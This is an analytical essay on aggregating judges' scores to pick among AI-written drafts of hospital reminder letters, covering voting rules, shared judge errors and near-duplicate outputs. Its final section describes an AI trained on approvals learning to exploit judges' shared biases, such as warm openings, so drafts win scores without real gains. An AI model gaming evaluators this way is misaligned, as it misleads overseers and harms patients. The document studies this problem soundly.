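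Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu (2023) point out in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* that averaging is the best rule for combining scores if the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A judge who uses the whole scale has more influence on an average than one who gives everything a 6 or a 7. The hospital can correct this by rescaling each judge's scores to the same mean and standard deviation.

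The median works well when errors are usually small but occasionally huge, such as when a judge reads the scale upside down. It is the maximum likelihood estimate of a draft's quality if errors follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. But with the normal errors of version A, choosing by the median of nine scores gives a gain of 1.37, about the same as the average of six, while the average of all nine gives 1.47. The median can also leave a judge with no influence. In an example from Delemazure and colleagues, two of three judges always give identical scores, so the median is always their score, whatever the third judge gives.

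### Rankings and pairwise contests

The *Borda count* gives a draft 15 points for each judge who ranks it first out of 16, 14 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0. Conitzer and Sandholm show that any rule that gives fixed points for each place makes the maximum likelihood choice under some model of how judges err. The Borda count does so if the probability that a judge puts the best draft in a given place falls by a constant factor with each step down, for example from 20% for first to 16% for second and 13% for third.

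Condorcet's own model assumes that each judge orders any two drafts correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that mistakes are independent. According to Conitzer and Sandholm, Condorcet worked out which ranking is most likely to be correct for two and three options, and Peyton Young did so for any number in 1988. It is the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences, a rule John Kemeny had already proposed in 1959.

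But the hospital needs one good letter rather than a ranking, and the draft at the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. List and Goodin report that which draft is most likely to be best depends on the judges' accuracy. It is the draft that wins all its pairwise contests if the judges are nearly always right about a pair, and the Borda winner if they are right only slightly more than half the time.

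Suppose three judges rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Draft A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but B has more Borda points, 7 to 6. If the judges get 65% of pairs right, Condorcet's model gives A a 55% chance of being best and B 43%. If they get 55% right, B's chance is 44% and A's is 40%. The two drafts are equally likely to be best when the judges get about 59% of pairs right.

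Judges can also compare drafts two at a time without ranking them all. The usual error models, such as Thurstone's, assume that a judge picks the better of two drafts more often when the gap in quality is larger. The analyst then finds the quality scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Sixteen drafts make 120 pairs, which is a lot of reading, but a shortlist of four makes only six.

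List and Goodin calculated how often each of several rules would select the best of three options when there are 51 independent judges. One of the rules, *instant runoff*, repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice.

| Chance that a judge ranks each option first (best option first) | Plurality | Pairwise contests | Borda | Instant runoff |
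|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 36.9% |

They conclude that the rules perform about equally well when the electorate is reasonably large. The hospital has far fewer judges and more options, so the information that plurality discards probably matters more. The options in these calculations are also all distinct, which an AI system's drafts often aren't.

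### When near-copies split the vote

Suppose ten judges face four drafts. Six of them prefer a short letter, which the AI has written in three nearly identical versions, and four prefer a long one. If the six divide their votes evenly, plurality gives this result:

| Draft | Short, version 1 | Short, version 2 | Short, version 3 | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

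The long letter wins, although 60% of the judges think every version of the short one is better. The error model behind plurality assumes that a judge who misses the best draft is equally likely to pick any other. That assumption fails here because most of the votes that miss the best draft go to its copies.

Scores solve the problem because a judge can give all three short versions an 8. If the six judges give each short version 8 and the long letter 5, and the other four give each short version 5 and the long letter 7, each short version averages 6.8 and the long letter 5.8. Each short version also beats the long letter by six to four in pairwise contests. The hospital can also group the copies, have the judges vote between short and long, and pick a version afterward. Instant runoff has much the same effect, and nobody has to define the groups, because a vote for an eliminated short version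 usually passes to another short version.

The Borda count has the opposite problem, because copies can help their original. Suppose six of ten judges prefer draft A to draft B, so A wins by 6 points to 4. If the AI adds a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, B wins by 14 to 12. The copy widens the gap between B and A for the judges who prefer B, and leaves it unchanged for the others. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that enough copies can overturn any Borda victory if at least one voter prefers the copied option to the winner.

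In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed *independence of clones* as a test for voting rules. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to one another. If a rule passes the test, removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group of clones or from outside it. Instant runoff passes, and so do ranked pairs and the Schulze method, which both work from pairwise contests. Most other well-known rules that use rankings fail.

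A drawback of rules that resist clones is that they can't be maximum likelihood estimators for independent errors. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) points out that, among rules that pick a winner from rankings, only those with fixed points for each place can be such estimators. (This holds for rules that treat all options alike and let a large enough block of votes outweigh any fixed number of others.) Instant runoff, for example, can choose the same draft for each of two groups of judges, yet choose a different one when the hospital pools their ballots. A maximum likelihood estimator can't do this, because if each group's votes are most probable when a certain draft is best, so are the pooled votes.

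Averaged scores avoid this trade-off because they aren't rankings. Copies do no harm if the judges score each draft on its own merits, though rescaling the scores lets copies slightly affect each judge's influence. This is a good reason to ask for scores when an AI writes the drafts.

Real near-copies are seldom perfect clones, since someone will usually rank another draft between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more options, all three clone-resistant rules lose their guarantee if even a tiny share of voters separates the near-copies in this way. The paper also examines 2,581 five-person panels that ranked four AI-written statements in the research behind the Habermas machine. In 36.5% of the panels, all five members ranked some pair of statements next to each other, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. When exactly one member separated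 a pair, removing either statement left the outcome unchanged, or changed it only by passing the removed statement's win to its near-copy, in 85% of cases under instant runoff, 83% under ranked pairs, 73% under plurality and 71% under Borda.

### Weighting judges by accuracy

Equal votes waste information when the hospital knows that some judges are better than others. When judges choose between two drafts and their errors are independent, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability *p* is the *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of her choice by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the two judges' weights are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The better judge therefore outweighs five of the less accurate judges but not six.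 When judges give scores, the corresponding weight is one divided by the judge's error variance.

The hospital rarely knows these accuracies. A method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 infers them from how the judges agree. Suppose several judges have answered the same 200 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of 200 drafts was clear enough to send. The method works like this:

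1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. For each judge, calculate how often she says yes when the provisional answer is yes, and no when it is no.
3. Use these rates to weight the judges' answers, and recalculate the probability that the correct answer to each question is yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Judges who often agree with well-supported answers gain weight, and judges who answer haphazardly lose it.

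The method assumes independent errors, so it can fail when judges make the same errors. Suppose three of five judges always give the same answer and are right 65% of the time, while the other two are independent and each right 80% of the time. The trio forms the majority on every question, so step 1 treats their answers as correct and step 2 estimates their accuracy as 100%. The two better judges agree with the trio only 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of the time, so they get very little weight, and the method is right 65% of the time. If the hospital counted the trio as one judge and took a simple majority of three, it would be right 85% of the time.

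### Confidence and surprise

Judges can also say how sure they are. In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people who had answered questions alone and took the answer of the more confident person in each pair. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right but lowered it on questions that most people got wrong. People who give the popular answer tend to be more confident in it, whether or not it is correct. In the hospital's misleading pairs, the judges who fall for a warm opening may well be more confident than those who don't.

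In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority. Each judge says which draft is better and predicts what share of the panel will choose each one. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" draft, the one that gets more votes than the judges predicted.

Suppose the hospital compares a warm draft with a blunt one. The warm draft is better in 60% of such pairs. Each judge has a 90% chance of voting for the warm draft when it is better and a 70% chance when it is worse. The judges know these percentages but not which kind of pair they are looking at. By Bayes' rule, a judge who favors the warm draft should predict that it will get 83% of the votes. A judge who favors the blunt draft should still predict 77% for the warm one, because she knows that warm drafts are popular even when they are worse.

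When the blunt draft is better, it gets 30% of the votes on average, but the judges predict only 19%. The rule therefore picks it, even though most judges voted against it. With nine judges, the rule is right in about 80% of these pairs, compared with 10% for a majority vote. In the other pairs, the rule is right only 77% of the time, while a majority vote is almost always right. Overall, the rule is right 79% of the time and a majority vote 64%.

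The example depends on several assumptions about the judges. Those who aren't swayed by the warm opening must realize that most colleagues will be, because if they expect everyone to agree with them, the blunt draft's share of the votes is no longer surprisingly high. The judges must also have an accurate idea of how such votes usually go and report their predictions honestly. At least one judge must recognize the better draft, or the rule can't select it.

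### A comparison on 1,200 claims

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these rules on one set of answers. Each of 376 online participants judged the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator dated from the 1960s. Half of the claims were true, and the researchers counted a combined judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%.

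| Rule | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 1 | about 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | nearly 70% |
| Average probability | 10 | about 73% |
| Average probability | 100 | about 75% |
| Average log-odds | 50 or more | about 77% |
| Average log-odds, corrected for each person's habits using 600 claims with known answers | 50 or more | about 82% |
| Model of each person's habits, without known answers | 50 or more | about 83% |

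Averaging can let one well-informed person outweigh two who are nearly guessing. If three people rate a claim as 90%, 45% and 45% likely to be true, the majority calls it false, but the average is 60%. Averaging the log-odds gives even more weight to extreme ratings, since going from 90% to 99% changes the log-odds much more than going from 50% to 59%.

The largest improvement came from correcting each person separately. Correcting everyone for the group's overall overconfidence didn't improve accuracy. The model in the last row works much like Dawid and Skene's method but uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and it performed better than theirs. It requires many ratings from each person. Nine judges who have scored 16 drafts don't provide enough, but they can still give scores instead of votes.

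The participants also had some knowledge and mistakes in common. Adding up everyone's log-odds, which is correct for independent and well-calibrated judges, produced combined probabilities that were much too close to 0% or 100%. Averaging the log-odds produced probabilities that were too cautious. Stinson and colleagues could correct both problems using about 100 claims that they already knew to be true or false.

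### Rules that allow for shared error

If the hospital knows which judges err together, it can average within each group first and then across groups. Reweighting an unbalanced panel this way helps less than recruiting a mixed one, and it can lower the gain. Suppose the managers on a panel of nine share one error and the receptionists share another, unrelated one, with the variances of version B. With six managers and three receptionists, giving the two groups equal weight raises the gain only from 1.28 to 1.29. With eight managers and one receptionist, it lowers the gain from 1.21 to 1.15, because half the weight then falls on one person, whose individual errors aren't averaged out.

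If nobody knows the groups, a rule has to infer them from the answers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and let this tendency depend on the correct answer. Agreement can then count *against* the answer the judges agree on. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time and vote as follows:

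| Correct answer | Both vote yes | Both vote no | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 5% | 70% |
| No | 35% | 55% | 10% |

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, two "yes" votes make "no" more likely than "yes", by 35 to 25. A rule that treats the votes as independent would count them as evidence for "yes".

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their rule on ten AI models from four companies. None of the rules they compared used correct answers. The weighted vote estimated the judges' accuracies from the agreement among them, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

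| What the AI judges decided | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Dependence-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

Like Kohli, Balasubramanian and colleagues found substantial ties even between models from different companies.

The rule would be hard to use with people. These results relied on 1,000 to 3,000 items that all ten models had judged. A panel of nine has 36 pairs of judges, and the rule needs two estimates for each pair, one for each possible correct answer. Few employees will read a thousand drafts, and those who do will tire or change their standards. Stinson and colleagues note that two people in an online crowd may have judged few or no items in common. A permanent team that makes many quick decisions about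 the same kind of AI output might collect enough data, but the hospital would still need drafts with measured attendance to check for an error that every judge shares.

### When the judges want different things

All of these weights and corrections treat disagreement as error. If a dissenting judge instead represents patients with different needs, giving her less weight reduces those patients' influence on the choice.

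Suppose the panel represents patients and its members split into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short letter | Translated letter | Detailed letter |
| 2 | Translated letter | Detailed letter | Short letter |
| 3 | Detailed letter | Short letter | Translated letter |

Two thirds of the members prefer the short letter to the translated one, two thirds prefer the translated one to the detailed one, and two thirds prefer the detailed one to the short one. These preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, so whichever letter the hospital sends, there is another that most members prefer. List and Goodin show that cycles become rare in large panels if one option is best and each judge is slightly more likely to favor it than any other. A cycle in a small panel may therefore be due to chance errors, in which case adding judges would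 probably remove it. But if the cycle comes from an even three-way split in what patients want, adding members in the same proportions won't help.

Averaging scores avoids cycles, but it can select a proposal that no judge ranked first. Suppose five of nine members want the letter to warn of a fee for missed appointments and four object. Each member gives 9 to a draft that matches their view and 1 to a draft that opposes it. The draft with the warning averages 5.4 and the draft without it averages 4.6. A third draft, which mentions the fee in a footnote, gets 6 from everyone and wins. This draft may be a fair compromise, or it may fail to warn people about the fee and still upset those who read the footnote.

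In 1950 Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options avoids all such problems. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, puts A above B whenever every member does, and orders A and B based only on how the members order those two. Arrow showed that any such rule makes one member a dictator, whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

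Rules that use scores fall outside Arrow's theorem, because scores contain more information than rankings. But the hospital can treat an average as a fair compromise only if it assumes that one member's 8 means the same as another's. Members who want a particular result also have a reason to exaggerate. If the five who favor the fee warning lowered their score for the footnote draft from 6 to 1, its average would fall to 3.2 and the draft with the warning would win.

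## When the options are many and nearly alike

So far, the 16 drafts have differed enough for a good choice to bring in noticeably more patients. Suppose instead that the AI writes one letter and rewords it 15 times. The standard deviation of quality, or *spread*, falls from 1 to 0.2, which in attendance is a fall from two percentage points to 0.4. Each judge still has an individual error variance of 4, with no shared error. The validity of nine judges falls from 0.83 to 0.2/√(0.04 + 4/9) = 0.29, and the hospital would need 225 judges to bring it back to 0.83.

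### The inverse-square rule

Dividing the top and bottom of the validity formula by the spread *σ<sub>q</sub>* shows where the 225 comes from:

validity = 1 / √(1 + *σ<sub>e</sub>*<sup>2</sup>/(*mσ<sub>q</sub>*<sup>2</sup>))

Validity depends on the number of judges *m* and the spread *σ<sub>q</sub>* only through the product *mσ<sub>q</sub>*<sup>2</sup>. To keep validity the same, the number of judges must therefore grow with the inverse square of the spread. Halving the spread requires four times as many judges, and cutting it to a fifth requires 25 times as many.

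The US National Institutes of Health once scored grant applications from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores to two decimal places. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* (Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan, 2008) calculates how many reviewers each level of precision requires if individual scores have a standard deviation of one point. Four reviewers, the number an advisory group had just recommended, can distinguish whole points. Distinguishing tenths takes 384 reviewers, and distinguishing hundredths takes almost 40,000.

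The one-point standard deviation came from undergraduates who rated proposals for short films, so the exact numbers may not hold for grants. Five of the film proposals ended up with averages between 3.46 and 3.64, and their order kept changing as more reviewers joined. One of them initially ranked poorly and settled in first place only after 25 reviews.

### Whether the errors shrink too

In version B, the judges all overrate warm openings, so their shared error has a variance of 1 and their individual error a variance of 3. If half of the near-copies open warmly and half don't, the shared error stays the same size. If all 16 open with the same sentence, the judges overrate them about equally, and the order hardly changes. The table assumes that in this case the shared error shrinks as much as the spread in quality does, to a standard deviation of 0.2.

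| Validity among near-copies | 1 judge | 9 | 25 | 225 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Shared error keeps its size | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Shared error shrinks with quality | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

If the shared error stays the same size, it is much larger than the small differences in quality, and even an unlimited panel chooses little better than at random. If it shrinks in proportion to those differences, an unlimited panel can still reach 0.71, as it could with the varied drafts. But individual errors are still large, so reaching 0.65 takes 225 judges, compared with nine for the varied drafts.

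Two judges' scores correlate at 0.26 if their shared error keeps its size and at only 0.03 if it shrinks, so low agreement rules out a large shared error. High agreement could come from a large shared error or from drafts that differ in quality more than the hospital thinks.

Settling the matter with attendance figures would take too long. Even with 10,000 patients per draft, chance alone shifts a draft's attendance by 0.4 percentage points, which is as large as the real differences between drafts, and testing all 16 drafts that precisely would use up 16 years of reminders. A quicker check is to have the AI write pairs of letters that differ only in a feature the panel has overrated before, such as warmth. If the panel still scores the warmer letter in each pair higher, pooling has not removed the judges' shared error.

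The assumption that individual errors stay the same size as options become more alike may be too pessimistic. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) models how easily people can tell which of two options is better. Ease depends on the difference in value divided by how much the options differ feature by feature. If both shrink to a fifth of their original size, the comparison is no harder than before. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a related model by Paulo Natenzon, in which a person's errors about similar options are correlated and so partly cancel when the person compares those options.

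Shubatt and Yang tested their model on choices between goods with a few numerical features, between lotteries, and between delayed payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose differently if it was among those with the hardest trade-offs than if it was among those with the easiest.

If the judges' individual errors shrank as much as the spread, nine judges would return to a validity of 0.83. That seems most plausible when a judge sees two near-copies side by side with the changes marked. A judge who scores them at different times is comparing separate impressions. Letters are also harder to compare feature by feature than phone tariffs.

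### How alike AI outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

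The similarity scores probably exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. But some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

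Proposals with similar wording can still differ in quality. For example, two letters can be identical except for a wrong phone number in one of them. Letters with hardly a phrase in common can also bring in the same number of patients. Someone therefore has to judge the proposals or observe their results to learn how much they differ in quality.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and collected 25 judgments comparing the answers in each of 500 pairs, where both answers responded to the same request. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Such a spread can mean that nobody sees much difference between the answers or that people want different things.

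AI judges' scores also correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI judges are poorly calibrated to such answers. But part of the drop was inevitable, because the correlation falls when answers differ less in quality and the judges' errors don't shrink to match.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined how often human votes can separate two generative models. People see an answer from each and vote for the better one. If the share of votes for the better model exceeds 50% by a margin *δ*, the number of independent votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

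2.63 / *δ*<sup>2</sup>

This is the inverse-square rule again. Lee counted a margin of 10 percentage points or less as a near-tie, which requires at least 263 votes and often many more:

| Type of comparison | Share that are near-ties |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users ask their own questions (34 pairs of models) | 17.6% |
| MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions (15 pairs of models) | 20% |
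| Images | 14.2% |
| Computer code | 41% |

Near-ties are a substantial minority of pairs. The median pair on Chatbot Arena had a margin of 32 points, large enough to detect with 26 votes, although Lee describes most comparisons in the abstract as having small margins. This median covers only pairs with at least 200 votes, and Lee notes that clear differences tend to attract more votes.

These comparisons are between models across many questions, and single answers from one model may well be closer to each other. In the hospital example, a judge prefers the better of two random drafts about 65% of the time if the drafts are varied and 53% of the time if they are near-copies. Lee's formula requires about 120 votes for the varied drafts and 2,600 for the near-copies.

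Even a tiny correlation between voters' errors can make a near-tie impossible to resolve. At a margin of five points, Lee's formula requires 1,051 independent votes. If the errors correlate at 0.001, an unlimited number of votes is equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, so no electorate is large enough. Lee found almost no such correlation on Chatbot Arena, but measured it among votes on the same question, and users there rarely ask the same question twice.

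### When a close result matters

Failing to find the best near-copy often loses little. In standard deviations of the original, varied drafts, a perfect choice gains 1.77 among those drafts but only 0.35 among the near-copies. Over 10,000 reminders, that is about 350 extra patients with the varied drafts and 70 with the near-copies. Choosing with nine judges would bring in about 20 of those 70, and choosing with 225 would bring in about 59. To gain those 39 patients, the extra 216 judges would have to read 3,456 drafts between them.

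This reasoning holds only if the drafts are nearly equal in quality, and the panel's failure to separate them doesn't prove that. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two options as unresolved if the confidence interval for their difference includes zero. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and one from −3 to 3 both include zero, but only the narrow one is evidence that the choice hardly matters. The hospital should decide in advance how large a difference it can ignore, and check whether the whole interval lies within that limit.

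Secure and insecure versions of a software feature can look the same to someone who tries them out. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave AI coding agents 186 requests for features that human programmers had once built with security flaws. The best combination of agent and model wrote working code for 57% of the requests, but the code was also secure for only 11.8% of them. So about four in five of its working solutions had a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

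Those models were from 2025, but *SecureVibe* (2026) still describes vulnerabilities in working AI-written code as a growing concern. People may also be overconfident about such code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

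The hospital's letters could have a similar flaw. Suppose two of the 16 near-copies leave out a line that tells patients on blood thinners to phone before their appointment. If the omission doesn't affect attendance, a trial that measures only attendance won't detect it. If each of nine judges has an independent 10% chance of noticing the omission, at least one will notice it 61% of the time. But if only one does, and she lowers her score from 8 to 1, the panel's average falls by only 0.8 points, which may not be enough to keep the letter from being selected.

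Adding judges who score overall quality is therefore a poor defense against rare, serious flaws. The hospital would do better to give one person a checklist of what every letter must contain and let any judge stop a draft until someone has looked into the objection.

### What more options add

If 16 drafts are too alike, the AI can easily write 1,000. The best of them will probably be better, but the improvement is slow. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of *k* normally distributed values, which is accurate for up to 100 million of them:

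expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *k*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

A perfect judge gains 1.77 from 16 drafts and 3.24 from 1,000, so reading over 60 times as many drafts less than doubles the gain. Real judges also have less time for each draft as the number of drafts grows. The table assumes that nine judges have a fixed total reading time, that halving the time per draft doubles the variance of their individual errors, and that they have no shared error.

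| Drafts | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, varied drafts | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 | 3.24 |
| Nine judges, varied drafts | 0.98 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Nine judges, near-copies | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The nine judges do best with 24 to 32 drafts when the drafts vary, but with only about seven when they are near-copies. Beyond those numbers, hurried reading harms their choices more than the extra drafts can improve them.

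Long lists are hard for AI judges too, although AI judges don't run out of time the way human judges do. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that in tests with up to 640 options, AI models chose the correct option less often as the lists grew. Comparing the options two at a time didn't prevent the decline. Some decline is unavoidable, since a longer list contains more wrong answers to pick.

### What to do with a close result

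A set of near-copies can still seem to have a clear winner. With nine judges and no shared error, the top near-copy's average score is about 1.2 points above the mean of all 16, compared with 2.1 points for varied drafts. On average, quality accounts for only 8% of the winner's lead among the near-copies but 69% among the varied drafts.

Public rankings of AI models have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks on which two of 173 models shared the top score of 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and ranked the models again on each sample. They estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.9 percentage points and that 13 models belonged in the leading group. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

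The hospital can test whether its drafts' average scores differ by more than chance would explain. It shuffles each judge's 16 scores at random among the drafts, recalculates the averages, and repeats this several thousand times. The drafts pass if their real averages vary more than the averages in 95% of the shuffles. Varied drafts would pass about nine times in ten, while near-copies would pass about one time in twelve, little more than the one in twenty expected if all the drafts were equally good.

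The hospital can also list the drafts that might be the best. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) develops a method that keeps every option whose score is close enough to the winner's. With nine judges and a standard allowance for comparing the winner with 15 others, "close enough" means within about 2.4 points. The list would include around ten of the 16 varied drafts and nearly all of the near-copies.

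An analyst who estimates such margins by resampling should draw judges, not individual scores, and keep each judge's scores together. In one simulation by Pandita and colleagues, resampling without tracking the raters lowered the estimated probability of a chance result from 4.5% to 1.9%, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

None of these tests detects an error that the judges share. If the judges' liking for warm openings is just as strong among the near-copies, the average of nine judges' scores for them has a reliability of 0.76 but a validity of only 0.17.

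If the scores don't separate the drafts, the top-scoring one is still the best guess, but the hospital loses little by declaring a tie and choosing the shortest letter, choosing the one that is easiest to translate, or drawing lots. Research funders already use lotteries to decide close cases. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating each application's rank with an interval of uncertainty and drawing lots among those whose intervals overlap the funding line.

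Funders that define a tie more broadly leave more applications to chance. The British Academy holds a draw among all applications for its small research grants that pass a quality threshold, and about 60% pass. By contrast, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels left only 8 of 134 applications to chance, and that some panel members had reservations about doing so.

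Often the hospital can avoid the tie by grouping the near-copies before anyone scores them. Suppose the 16 drafts are four different letters in four versions each, with a spread of 0.2 among the versions of a letter and a total spread of 1. There is no shared error. Nine judges could use their time in these ways:

| What nine judges read | Readings | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each letter | 36 | 0.86 |
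| All 16 drafts, choosing first the best letter and then its best version | 144 | 1.01 |
| 16 different letters | 144 | 1.47 |

Choosing among the versions contributes only 0.06 of the 1.01, so the judges' time is better spent on different letters, if the AI can write them. Grouping near-copies also stops them from splitting the vote.

If the proposals are all near-copies, the hospital can send them back and ask for something different. A general request for originality may not be enough. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to act as a poet. All five made the answers measurably more varied, and the strongest ones made the most common idea less dominant. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the answers were good. The hospital could instead specify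 the differences, by asking for one letter that explains how to reschedule, one that gives directions to the clinic and one that describes what a missed appointment costs.

A more varied set of drafts may be better to choose from even if its drafts are worse on average. If the new set restores the original spread of 1, nine judges gain 1.47 by choosing from it, compared with 0.10 from the near-copies. The hospital would then do better with the varied set unless its average draft brought in over 2.7 percentage points fewer patients than the average near-copy.

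## When the AI is trained to win the judges' approval

So far, the AI writing the drafts has had no information about the judges. That changes if the hospital trains the AI on a record of the winning letters, or just includes past winners as examples in its request to the AI. AI developers do something similar on a large scale with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's judgments of an AI's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the AI to write answers that the second model scores highly.

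### What the AI learns from approvals

In version B, where every judge overrates warm openings, the draft chosen by the nine judges exceeds the average draft by 1.16 standard deviations in quality, 1.16 in shared error and 0.39 in individual error. The AI can copy the warm opening because it is in the text, but studying the winners won't help it repeat the individual error, which comes from accidents such as a misread sentence.

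A letter's opening is probably easier to imitate than whatever makes patients turn up. Suppose the AI reproduces four fifths of the winners' shared error but only one fifth of their quality. The average draft then gains 0.93 in shared error and 0.23 in quality, so only a fifth of the rise in its scores is real improvement. If a single judge had picked the winners, the gains would have been 0.63 and 0.16, because more of each winner's lead would have been luck. Averaging the judges' scores removes errors that no proposer can predict but leaves the shared ones, which the AI can learn. The AI therefore learns both quality and shared error faster from a panel's approvals than from a single judge's.

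Training worsens the judges' choice when it makes the drafts differ more in appeal, for example because the AI has learned several ways to please the judges and uses them to varying degrees. Making every draft equally warm wouldn't affect the choice. The next table assumes that training raises the variance of the shared error from 1 to 4 and leaves the spread of quality unchanged.

| How far the winner exceeds the average draft | One judge | Nine judges | Unlimited |
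|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, before training | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Shared error, before training | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Quality, after training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Shared error, after training | 2.50 | 3.06 | 3.16 |

After the AI is trained to win the judges' approval, selection by nine judges yields a smaller gain than selection by one judge did before training, and even an unlimited panel only matches that earlier gain. Nine judges still choose better than one, but they now select mainly for how appealing a proposal is.

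The validity of the nine judges' average falls from 0.65 to 0.43, but the hospital would have trouble noticing, because nobody can see the fall without attendance figures. Meanwhile, the correlation between two judges' scores rises from 0.40 to 0.63, and the reliability of the average rises from 0.86 to 0.94.

The fourfold increase is an assumption. If training instead made the drafts more uniform in their appeal and cut the variance of the shared error to 0.25, nine judges would gain 1.40. The table also leaves out any improvement in the average draft. If training raises average quality by more than 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.8 percentage points of attendance, the hospital is better off even though its panel chooses less well.

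### When choosing harder makes things worse

In this model, choosing from more drafts never hurts because a higher score always means higher expected quality, but that can change if quality and appeal compete. A letter has limited space, so each extra warm sentence may push out directions to the clinic. The covariance between the panel's score and quality is the variance of quality plus the covariance between quality and shared error. If quality and shared error correlate at −0.5 after training, the sum is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, and the panel chooses no better than a random pick. At −0.6, nine judges pick a draft 0.21 standard deviations worse than a random one, while a single judge picks one only 0.15 worse.

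Rare, extreme errors have a similar effect. The next table uses version B before training, except that one draft in every 100 contains something that misleads all the judges so badly that the panel always picks it. That draft's quality is one standard deviation below average. The judges read every draft equally carefully.

| Drafts | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one draft is misleading | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
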